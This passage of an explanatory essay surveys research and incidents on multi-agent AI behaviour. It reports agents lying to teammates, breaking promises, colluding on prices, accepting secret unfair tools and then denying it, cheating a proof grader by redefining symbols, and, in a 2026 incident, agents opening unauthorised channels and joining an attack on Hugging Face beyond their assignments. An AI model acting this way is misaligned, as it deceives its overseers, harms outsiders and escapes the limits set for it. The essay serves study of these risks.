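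Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learns to lie. They trained teams of small neural networks to move around a grid and exchange messages with nearby teammates. In two tasks, six agents had to cover all or half of a map quickly, and each earned points for entering unvisited cells. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without blocking one another. The training rule raised the sum of all the agents' rewards, so the agents in effect shared a joint reward.

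Next, they replaced one agent with a selfish one that learned to maximise its own reward while its teammates stayed fixed. They ran this with and without letting the selfish agent send messages. Finally, they let the teammates resume training alongside it. The table shows the average score per agent.

| Task and group | Original team | Selfish agent silent | Selfish agent sends messages | Team retrained |
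|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map, team | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Whole map, selfish agent | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Half map, team | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Half map, selfish agent | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Own goals, team | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| Own goals, selfish agent | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

Being able to send messages more than doubled the selfish agent's score in every task. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct from a message what its sender had seen. The cooperative agents' messages were truthful and the selfish agent's were false, although nobody had rewarded it for lying. In the map tasks, its messages misrepresented which cells the group had already covered. On a map where the selfish agent did not compete with the others for cells, its messages made no difference to anyone's score.

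Retraining took away the selfish agent's advantage and left it worse off than if it had stayed silent. The team could have achieved this by ignoring all messages, but that does not seem to be the whole explanation, because retrained teams outscored teams trained without communication on the half map (50.8 against 38.9) and in the task with separate goals (27.1 against 22.4). On the whole map, however, the retrained team scored slightly lower (60.8 against 63.2).

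The recovery was also less complete than it looks. In both map tasks, the six agents together earned almost exactly as much after retraining as during the deception, about 16 percent less than the original team, so retraining mostly changed which agents got the points. The group as a whole recovered most of its loss only in the task with separate goals.

The experiment varied only the sender's training reward. All the listeners had trained on the team's total reward, so the experiment does not show whether selfishly trained listeners would have been harder to fool. The selfish agent also had an advantage that a real attacker would usually lack, because its training procedure could calculate exactly how each teammate's action depended on its messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok left for later work the question of what happens when both sides keep learning.

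### One liar among four scouts

Language models learn a great deal about deception from their training text, so they might do better than these small networks. Anthropic tested this in August 2026. A Claude model had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, for example how fast a route was. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. The scouts' reports overlapped, so its lies would eventually contradict an honest scout. The model did not know that any scout might be unreliable.

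Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" drops a scout as soon as two others have contradicted it. When the bad scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62 percent, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. Newer models generally closed more of the gap between trusting every report and knowing from the start which reports were false.

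Mythos 5 also did best on Anthropic's hidden-profile test, where groups fail by giving too little weight to what only one member knows. Anthropic points out that making a model more sceptical across the board would improve its result on one of the two tests and worsen it on the other. Mythos 5 did well on both, which shows that a model can learn to distinguish a member who is lying from one who knows something the others don't, at least when the liar keeps contradicting others.

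Anthropic tested finished models and did not vary how they were trained, so the improvement cannot be credited to any particular reward. The liar was also weak, because it did not adapt to what the model believed, time its lies strategically or have an accomplice. Anthropic concludes that all its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but are not disposed to act on this unless prompted.

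### Telling an opponent too much

A hostile partner can do harm just by listening, without sending any false reports. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) measures this risk with a version of the board game The Chameleon. Four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know which word is the secret one, but not who else knows it. The fourth, the chameleon, has only the list. Each player in turn says one word, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. If they pick the right player, the chameleon can still win by guessing the secret word.

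The three informed players have to say something close enough to the secret for each other to recognise, yet vague enough that the chameleon learns little. They could instead say nothing informative and always vote for the first player. This would catch the chameleon one time in four, and the chameleon would then guess the secret wrong 15 times out of 16, so the informed players would win 23 percent of games.

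The language models did much worse than that. The table shows the results of 100 games for each model, with the same model in all four roles.

| Model | Chameleon identified | Secret guessed once identified | Informed players win |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 91% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% |
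| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% |

The informed players were good at spotting the chameleon but gave the secret away in the process. In games between copies of GPT-4.1, the first informed player's word alone let the chameleon guess the secret about 85 percent of the time, and later words added little. GPT-5's score of zero also reflects its skill as the chameleon, since no other model's team won more than 6 percent of games against it.

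Sharing can work in this game if the players agree on a method beforehand. Karabag and colleagues describe one, which is easiest to follow with 15 words and players who may name groups of words. The first player names 12 words that include the secret, the next names 9 of those 12, and so on down to 6 and 3. The chameleon has to drop three words without knowing the secret. If it drops the secret word, the informed players notice at once and say nothing more, so the chameleon has to guess among the three words it dropped. By their formula, the informed players win at least 33 percent of games. Partners learn from each message whether its sender knows the secret, while the list narrows only a little.

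Asking the models to be cryptic hardly helped. Llama's chameleon guessed the secret 68 percent of the time instead of 86, but the informed players identified the chameleon half as often, so their win rate rose only from 6 to 7 percent. Karabag and colleagues had more success with steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes. They took the pattern from the difference between the model's activity when told to reveal information and when told to conceal it. Steering raised the informed players' win rate to 11 percent for Llama and 18 percent for Qwen, still lower than they could have achieved by saying nothing useful. The researchers suggest that models can conceal information but underestimate how much others can infer from a hint.

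This study, too, tested only finished models. Its result fits what one would expect from models trained mainly to be informative, but it did not include a version trained on a different reward for comparison. Each player also had to speak exactly once, in a fixed order, so players could not wait to see who seemed trustworthy.

### Promises before a shared bill

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models build up experience of one another. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do and then chose its action. It then saw everyone's announcements and actions, and rated each other agent's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. These ratings were part of its instructions in the next round.

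How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. When all five agents were copies of the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 broke its word in 96.7 percent of cases in one game and 15.3 percent in another. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0 to 61.9 percent, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick's from 10.2 to 98.6 percent. In the games with the most broken promises, the models had usually stated in their private plans that they would break them. A model's honesty in one game is therefore weak evidence of its honesty in another.

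The most harmful case was the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a bill and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. The payoffs that Shi and colleagues report fit a simple rule:

cheap dish: 3 − 1.2k, expensive dish: 6.8 − 1.2k,

where k is the number of other diners who order the expensive dish. Whatever the rest do, a diner gains 3.8 points by switching to the expensive dish and costs the other four 4.8 points in total. Five cheap orders earn everyone 3 points and five expensive ones earn everyone 2.

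One Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 points, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 against their 2.62. These are the scores that would result if the majority always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one about a third of the time with GPT and half the time with Claude. The gap lasted all ten rounds, although Llama could see each time who had broken a promise. When Llama announced last, after hearing everyone else, it earned even less.

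Shi and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the models treat announcements. Llama acts as if a promise to order the cheap dish were binding, while GPT and Claude treat it as non-binding. Games between five Llama agents make this explanation less certain. Nearly every agent announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so Llama's cheap orders did not depend on hearing others promise the same. Llama may simply be inclined to order the cheap dish, in which case it would lose to selfish partners whether or not it believed them.

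When GPT and Claude played together, their announcements became honest, but their behavior didn't change. In the first round, both promised to order cheaply and then mostly ordered the expensive dish. By the fourth, they truthfully announced that they would order the expensive dish, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0. Their payoffs stayed at 2 points throughout. A high trust rating therefore means only that a partner is predictable, since an agent can be honest about refusing to cooperate.

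Partners exploited Llama much less in the public goods game, with gaps of up to 0.45 points, and less still in the other games with mixed groups. The exploitation was severe only where an agent's restraint directly gave its partners points. The experiment used finished models and did not vary their training.

### One uncooperative agent at a shared fishery

A single exploiter can also ruin a common resource. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) simulated four agents that discuss each month how many fish to catch and then decide in private. The fishery could last up to 12 rounds. In some runs, they instructed one agent to be uncooperative in one of six ways, such as greed, threats or false promises. Another model wrote several plans for this agent, chose the best and revised it after every round.

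| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Rounds survived, one uncooperative | Runs that lasted 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 100% | 6.0 | 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 100% | 5.2 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 80% | 3.5 | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 20% | 2.0 | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 33% | 4.6 | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 | 0% |

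Cooperative agents kept the system perfectly stable only when they ran on the two GPT models, although the abstract states this of cooperative agents in general. Groups of Mistral 7B exhausted the fishery in the first round even without an uncooperative member. Where the normal group could manage the resource, adding one uncooperative member usually destroyed the resource.

The collapse could have happened even if the other three were not gullible. In one greedy plan, the agent announced that it would take 25 units every month until nothing was left, and the others could not prevent that with words alone. Liars did less damage than openly greedy agents because they took units more gradually.

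The least destructive of the six behaviours was punishment, which resembles tit-for-tat. In one such plan, an agent fished moderately for six rounds and warned that it would retaliate if anyone took more than 8 units. When another agent took 15, the first agent took 40 in every remaining round. Unlike retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma, which hurts only the partner who defected, retaliation at a shared fishery hurts everyone. An agent that has learned to answer exploitation in kind could therefore finish depleting the stock that the exploiter overfished.

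Stronger attacks also did more damage. In tests with GPT-4.1-mini, a composite score for the health of the system fell to about 51 when the uncooperative agent followed a single unrevised plan, and to about 16 when it used the full procedure of selecting and revising plans. A group that withstands a simple saboteur may therefore fail against one that adapts its plans.

### Unfamiliar partners and the training reward

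Most of these tests don't show whether training with a joint reward makes agents easier to exploit. Melting Pot, a set of more than 80 test scenarios, addresses this question more directly. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) let agents train freely in a game, then placed them in the same game with partners they had never met. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority and a few strangers join them. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to adapt to how the strangers play. The games include social dilemmas, team contests and pure coordination, for 2 to 16 players.

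Leibo and colleagues compared agents trained for their own reward with agents trained for the group's total, and found that collective reward often made behaviour less robust to new social situations. This is probably because agents trained for their own reward have to learn to cope with selfish partners, whereas a joint reward removes selfish behaviour from training. Joint reward can also encourage a fixed division of labour, with one agent cleaning the river while the others pick berries. This fails when a randomly drawn test group has no cleaners or only cleaners.

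Melting Pot's scoring also puts prosocial agents at a disadvantage. The main measure counts only what the tested agents earn, so an agent that gives up some of its own reward to help strangers gets no credit for it. Leibo and colleagues suggest tracking the strangers' earnings as a secondary measure. Their agents were small networks, and none of the games were about language or communication, so the finding is about exploitation in general and applies only indirectly to sharing information.

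This result does agree with the later one from Trust-and-Split, where language models trained on a joint reward earned less against greedy partners than greedy agents earned against each other. These two comparisons are the best evidence on this point because both varied the training reward and then changed the partner after training.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of test to language models. It reports on a 2024 contest in which participants designed agents for five settings, including haggling over prices, organising workers and agreeing on which pub to visit. The organisers supplied the language models, and participants could write only the surrounding program, which might store memories or add calculations. Participants did not know the situations or partners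 in the final round. Some of those partners were naive altruists, some were stubborn and some cooperated only with cooperators.

The agents had moderate success in negotiation but struggled where they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. The weakness in enforcement matters here because a group needs to enforce its norms when one member exploits the rest. But Smith and colleagues designed every scenario so that agents did well by finding mutual gains. The contest is therefore a better test of whether an agent can cooperate with strangers than of whether it can tell when to stop cooperating.

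The table separates the studies that varied the reward from those that did not.

| Study | Reward in training | Partner in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | The agent's own, not varied | Scripted anti-expert |
| Blumenkamp and Prorok | Varied: team total or own | Selfish agent trained against the team |
| Leibo and colleagues | Varied: group total or own | Unfamiliar trained agents |
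| Anthropic | Finished models | One scripted liar among four scouts |
| Karabag and colleagues | Finished models | Hidden opponent who listens |
| Shi and colleagues | Finished models | Other models that may break promises |
| Kulshreshtha and colleagues | Finished models | One agent told to be uncooperative |
| Smith and colleagues | Finished models | Unfamiliar characters |

No study in the table trained language models on different rewards and then exposed them to a partner that lied about private information. The closest is the Trust-and-Split experiment in which a new agent learned to lie to a fixed opponent, but none of the opponents it faced had been trained on a joint reward.

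### Cross-checking, reputation and practice

An agent can compare reports from several sources. Suppose the question has two equally likely answers and each source is wrong with probability q, independently of the others. If two sources agree, the probability that both are wrong is

q² / [q² + (1 − q)²].

With q = 20 percent, this comes to about 6 percent. If the limit is 10 percent, one such source is too unreliable, but two that agree are reliable enough. If the sources coordinate their lies, the risk stays at 20 percent even with two.

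Copies of one model may also make the same mistake without coordinating. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name. Agreement between copies is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people.

Private information is a more basic limit on cross-checking, because in a hidden-profile task, a rule that discards whatever a second source can't confirm would discard the facts that reveal the right answer. Agents can sometimes check such a fact against the world instead. If a check takes c points from an agent's score and settles whether a report is true, an agent that would otherwise have acted on the report should run it when c is below q × L. With q = 5 percent and L = 9, that limit is 0.45 points, almost half of what a correct act gains.

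An agent that relies on reputation judges a partner's next report by its past ones. Suppose the agent knows nothing about a new partner and considers every rate of lying equally likely. After n true reports, the probability that the next is false is 1/(n + 2), which falls below 10 percent after nine reports. This calculation assumes that the partner lies at a constant rate, but a clever exploiter doesn't. It can tell the truth nine times about small matters and lie on the tenth, when much more is at stake.

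Reputation also works only if partners keep the same identities and agents later find out who told the truth. Anthropic notes that today's agents have no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them, and that an operator can copy or repurpose an agent at will. A good record of partners' behavior also helps an agent only if it acts on that record. Llama had ten rounds of evidence about the other diners but kept ordering the cheap dish.

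Detection by another model also has gaps. In the 2026 version of their study, Kulshreshtha and colleagues tested defences that used language models to look for uncooperative behaviour. The models caught some kinds, but others remained largely undetectable.

Developers can also include false messages in training, so that agents get more reward for careful trust than for blind trust. The retrained teams in the grid tasks show that this can work against a liar the agents have met, and mixed-pool training applies the same idea by varying the partners. Shah and colleagues report that the developers of the agent that followed the anti-expert suggested training it with a wider range of partners, so that it learns to be selective about whom it copies. In a different game, Shah and colleagues confirmed that more varied training prevented a similar failure, but they warn that developers can't anticipate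 every kind of variety that will matter.

An agent trained with too many liars would make the opposite mistake and ignore honest partners. If 20 percent of training reports are false and the agent cannot tell who sends them, its best policy with G = 1 and L = 9 is to ignore every report. Deployed among honest partners, it would then miss a one-point gain on each report it could have used. Training therefore needs both honest and dishonest partners, with enough evidence in their behaviour for the agent to tell them apart.

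Shah and colleagues also suggest keeping several versions of an agent that all did well in training and asking a person whenever the versions disagree. If some had learned to follow any partner and others to follow only partners that earn them points, they would disagree soon after the anti-expert's first mistake. But a system that requires unanimous agreement may ask for help too often to be useful.

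## When agents cooperate against a third party

An agent that recognises liars and cooperates only with honest partners can still harm someone outside the group, as two agents harmed the buyer when they accepted supplier C's secret bonus. Whether lasting cooperation is desirable therefore depends on who belongs to the group and whom it harms. For example, sellers can cooperate on prices at their customers' expense.

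### Three sellers and their customers

Suppose three firms buy the same product for 10 a unit and resell it at whole-number prices. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers that tie for cheapest split the sales equally. If the lowest price is p, customers buy

30 × (20 − p)

units in total. Each firm tells its pricing agent to earn as much as it can. In the table, the customers' gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they actually paid.

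| Prices | Units sold | Profit per seller | Total profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 11 | 270 | 90 | 270 | 1,215 |
| All at 15 | 150 | 250 | 750 | 375 |
| One at 14, two at 15 | 180 | 720 for the cheapest, 0 for the others | 720 | 540 |

If the agents compete, they undercut one another until the price reaches 11, where another cut would leave no profit. If they all charge 15, the firms together earn 480 more and the customers lose 840. Nobody receives the remaining 360, because some customers who would have bought at 11 now go without.

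An agent that breaks ranks and charges 14 takes the whole market and earns 720 in that round. Suppose the others respond by charging 11 from then on, which leaves it with 90 a round. If δ is the chance that another round follows, staying at 15 is worthwhile when

250 / (1 − δ) ≥ 720 + 90 × δ / (1 − δ),

which means δ must be at least about 75 percent. With eight sellers, each one's share of the high profit is smaller, and the minimum rises to about 91 percent.

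The sellers are in a social dilemma with one another, and charging 15 as long as the others do is their version of tit-for-tat. Training that teaches selfish agents to reciprocate could therefore teach them to keep prices high. A joint reward for the three sellers would encourage high prices more directly, because together they earn the most, 750, by charging 15. But if the joint reward also counted the customers' gain, it would favour the low price, which produces a total of 1,485, compared with 1,125 at the high price.

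A competitive reward could also remove the motive to collude. If each seller's score were its own profit minus its rivals' average profit, sellers would gain nothing by raising prices together. In practice, though, firms usually want their agents to maximise profit.

### Matching prices without talking

Anthropic ran a similar market in August 2026. Three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they soon began to collude. In the first round, one pointed out that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

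Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public price board. Banning private messages would therefore not have stopped the price matching.

Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, because the three sellers in the example also charge the same price when they compete. The price level would distinguish the two cases. Anthropic describes the behaviour in runs without private channels as collusion, but doesn't report final prices or how often it happened. The runs with a private channel are clearer evidence of collusion because the agents stated their agreement.

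Anthropic links the collusion to how similarly the agents behave. Agents that run on the same model with similar instructions tend to make the same choice, so each can match the others without agreeing to. But similarity can also undermine cooperation. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their own rewards.

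The pricing game did not vary the models' training, but a change in Anthropic's own training gives some indirect evidence. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition between agents. Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in the simulation after Anthropic introduced training meant to help it resist hostile agents. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training and to separate business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Claude Opus 4.8.

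Successive models differ in many ways, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. But it suggests that training agents for competitive settings can teach them to collude, even without a joint reward. An agent that learns to protect its profits from rivals may find that making a deal with them works best.

### When models can choose an unfair advantage

Anthropic's sellers did not need to ask for a way to collude. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether models would accept one voluntarily. One of four players was offered a secret tool, described as unfair to the others, and could refuse it without penalty. A player that accepted chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. Of the two tools tested, one was a private channel between the partners, and the other gave both of them strategic hints.

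The experiments used two games. In Liar's Bar, players hold hidden cards and take turns laying some face down, claiming that they match a target card. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and failed challenges bring players closer to elimination. Two allies can show each other their hands and agree never to challenge each other. The other game is a text version of Cleanup, the social dilemma about apples and a polluted river. Players can freeze one another for five steps, so allies can spare each other and freeze everyone else.

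Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time. The table shows acceptance rates for seven of them under three wordings. In each cell, the first number is for the private channel and the second is for the hints. The neutral wording still described access as private and exclusive, but not as unfair.

| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral wording | Ethical concerns raised |
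|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100%, 98% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 3%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 49% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0%, 0% | 58%, 90% | 0%, 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 95%, 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 81%, 83% |

The models' explanations show that they often understood the offer. GPT-4.1 frequently acknowledged that the tool was unfair and accepted it for the strategic benefit, while Claude cited fairness and refused. Explicitly mentioning ethics made most of the larger models refuse, but someone trying to recruit an agent into a scheme would have no reason to mention it.

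Claude and Qwen stopped refusing when the wording was neutral, although the tools were the same. Zeng and Rudzicz found the same pattern in four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Some of the recent models also denied having accepted the offer when only their public report was visible. A developer who tests a model only with offers labelled "unfair" could therefore wrongly conclude that it refuses to collude.

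The instruction to maximise survival and points explains part of the result. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed it, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 percent. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24 percent for the hints and 68 percent for the channel. But GPT-4.1 still always accepted the channel, and the eight open-weight models didn't change their answers.

The models may also have assumed that the tools were allowed, because in the baseline wording the offer came from the game's designer. When the wording didn't say who made the offer, GPT-4.1 accepted the channel only 52 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-7B never did, though both still always accepted the hints. A model that accepts a designer's offer in a bluffing game would not necessarily join a cartel.

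One model's refusal can also block an alliance. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner for the hints. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3 percent of the hint offers to GPT-4.1 led to a working alliance. If all the agents were copies of one willing model, there would be no such refusals to block an alliance.

Zeng and Rudzicz used four small open models to see how the tools affected play. In Liar's Bar, allies with a private channel challenged 31 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent without one, and their scores rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. About 80 percent of their messages revealed private cards, and 74 percent contained a promise not to challenge the partner. Joint-reward training is supposed to encourage sharing private information with a partner, but here that sharing put the other players at a disadvantage.

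The players outside the alliance also fell behind in Cleanup. Zeng and Rudzicz measured equality as

E = 1 − Σ|Wᵢ − Wⱼ| / (2n × ΣWᵢ),

where Wᵢ is player i's total score, n is the number of players, and the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of players. Equal scores give E = 1. Equality was 0.94 without tools, 0.79 with the hints and 0.67 with the channel. The last figure is what one would get if each of the two allies scored five times as much as each of the two outsiders.

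The results for the hints are weaker evidence of the models' own tendencies, because in Liar's Bar the hints told allies not to challenge each other. With the private channel, the agents had to work out their strategy themselves. None of the models were trained in these games, so the experiment does not show which earlier rewards made them willing to collude.

### The same channels for cheating and protest

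Communication can also help agents oppose a scheme that harms outsiders. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that Google DeepMind saw agents use the same channels to spread cheating and to fight it. In DeepMind's study, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library. The system prompt forbade cheating, and an automatic grader checked the proofs.

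In the first 57 minutes, the agents genuinely solved 37 problems. One agent then found that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture so that the statement became trivially true. The system automatically added every accepted proof to the library, where other agents found the trick and copied it. Within 27 minutes, they had used it to "solve" the remaining 34 problems.

| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
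|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the ban and cheated |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working and did not notice |

The agents had instructions to collaborate, but each problem went permanently to whoever submitted a proof first. Each problem won by cheating therefore left one fewer for the honest agents. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how this influenced the agents that turned to cheating. One saw that others had cheated without consequences and concluded that the threat of punishment was probably a bluff. Another saw the problems running out and decided to cheat faster.

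Rivalry therefore contributed to the cheating, while information sharing spread the method. The cheating agents did not share a reward, and some were racing one another. They harmed the organisers, who wanted real proofs, and the agents still working honestly.

The whistleblowers used the same open channels. One agent inspected the library, worked out what had happened and privately warned three others. Another confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it and posted a public warning. Some demanded that the organisers take away the cheats' credit. But nobody monitored the complaints during the run, and the agents could not remove a false proof or penalise whoever submitted it.

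DeepMind's researchers conclude that developers should give agents open, monitored channels and rules for settling disputes. According to The Indian Express, they argue that agents without a legitimate channel will set up hidden ones. The experiment supports the recommendation for rules, since the warnings had no effect without enforcement. It is weaker evidence that open channels reduce cheating, because the trick spread so fast through the open library.

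The Next Web reports that the pattern recurred in independent runs. However, one of the whistleblowers guessed that the exercise was an alignment test, and agents that suspect a test may behave better than they otherwise would. All the agents ran on the same model, which shows that copies of one model can end up on opposite sides depending on what they see. Anderson still recommends monitors from a different model family, because copies can also fail together.

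### Helping the group at one's own cost

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a more serious case. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately in a security evaluation, with no permission to communicate, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

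METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that the group's progress often depended on agents willing to risk failing their own tasks. Some of these agents ended up cutting their own runs short while giving the others useful information. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignments, but joined because they thought it would help and were generally inclined to help their peers.

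A simple calculation shows when a reward would favour such a sacrifice. Suppose an agent gives up a chance p of solving its own task, and this raises the chance of success of each of m other agents by d. With w as the weight its reward puts on each of the others' success, as in the supplier game, the sacrifice is worthwhile when

w × m × d > p.

If an agent gives up a 10 percent chance of success to raise four others' chances by 5 percentage points each, the group's expected number of successes rises by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. An agent with a joint reward (w = 1) would make this sacrifice, but one rewarded only for its own result (w = 0) would not.

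*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that OpenAI trained the agents in groups where each agent submitted an answer and all received the total score. Such training can favour agents that give up their own answer to help the rest. The agents might then carry this habit into an evaluation where they don't share a score.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly supports this explanation. OpenAI trains some agents to work together on one task, and it believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from this training. OpenAI also notes that it has used team rewards before. In the video game Dota 2, a setting called "team spirit" determined how much each agent's reward depended on its own result versus the team's average.

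But OpenAI also names reward hacking as a primary cause of the incident. Many agents were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed came from the 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. An agent that pursues only its own score has good reason to ask others for help, and to answer them if it expects something in return. It also loses little by sharing information, because it keeps its own copy.

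Even some of the agents that made sacrifices may have lost nothing by doing so. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose. For such an agent, p is close to zero, so even a slight inclination to help would be enough. According to a comment on the post, one agent that still had a chance to score weighed the group's benefit against its own risk and withdrew. The post itself mentions agents that helped after completing their tasks. Their help is harder to explain as pursuit of their own reward, although they too had no score left to sacrifice.

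Another explanation in the comment is that the agents had learned to follow instructions from other agents. Developers often have one agent, the orchestrator, assign parts of a job to subagents. If training rewards subagents for obeying, they may also obey an unfamiliar agent that tells them to give up their own task. Anderson also connects the incident to subagent training and notes that OpenAI believes this training played an important role in making agents defer to one another.

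The commenter's proposed alternative to group reward assumes that subagents receive credit for the orchestrator's result. When the orchestrator and its subagents all receive the same score for that result, the score is a joint reward. The disagreement is therefore about whether the reward taught the agents to care about the group's total or to obey its leaders. Agents that cared about the total should have made sacrifices when the expected benefit was large, while obedient agents should have made them when another agent told them to. The commenter finds examples of both in METR's investigation.

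In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, suggests two causes besides shared reward. Training to be agreeable may make models give in to repeated pressure, and human writing is full of stories of solidarity and self-sacrifice. He presents all three explanations as hypotheses.

### Why the cause remains unknown

Several kinds of training could have produced similar behaviour.

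| Possible training | Reward | What agents might carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Agents each submit an answer and share the total score | Joint | Sacrificing their own score when others gain more |
| Subagents receive credit for the orchestrator's result | Joint | Obeying other agents |
| Agents work side by side, each for its own score | Individual | Trading help and copying answers |
| Agents work alone on tasks with flawed scoring | Individual | Using any available means, including other agents, to raise their score |

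OpenAI has confirmed that it trains agents together, but agents trained together do not necessarily share a reward. Anderson says that public information about the leading laboratories shows only subagent training and does not establish how they divide the reward. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

OpenAI measured increases in both complex cheating and unauthorised communication during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. These measurements don't settle the question either, because the increases could be explained by cooperation spreading too far or by agents learning that cheating was rewarded and that other agents could help them cheat.

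Comparing companies is also inconclusive. The post argues that intelligence alone does not explain how OpenAI's agents behaved, because Anthropic's agents cooperated much less smoothly in its August experiments. But Anderson cites a case in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across supposedly separate test runs. The companies' models, training and tests all differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

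The absence of whistleblowers in the July incident is similarly hard to interpret. Anderson suggests that agents probably found the hidden channel only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so few of them would have been likely to object. By contrast, DeepMind's agents all had access to the open channels from the start, whether or not they were inclined to cheat. Avalon-M1's agents, which did train on a joint reward, almost stopped reporting to humans in two scenarios, but that experiment didn't include a model trained on a different reward for comparison.

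The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement-learning runs. To test whether joint reward played a role, investigators would need to know which agents received which scores. They could then train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with a joint reward and one with individual rewards, and give both the opportunity to help other agents in ways that harm an outsider. To distinguish cooperation from ordinary pursuit of reward, the test would need some agents to have a real chance of success that they must give up in order to help.
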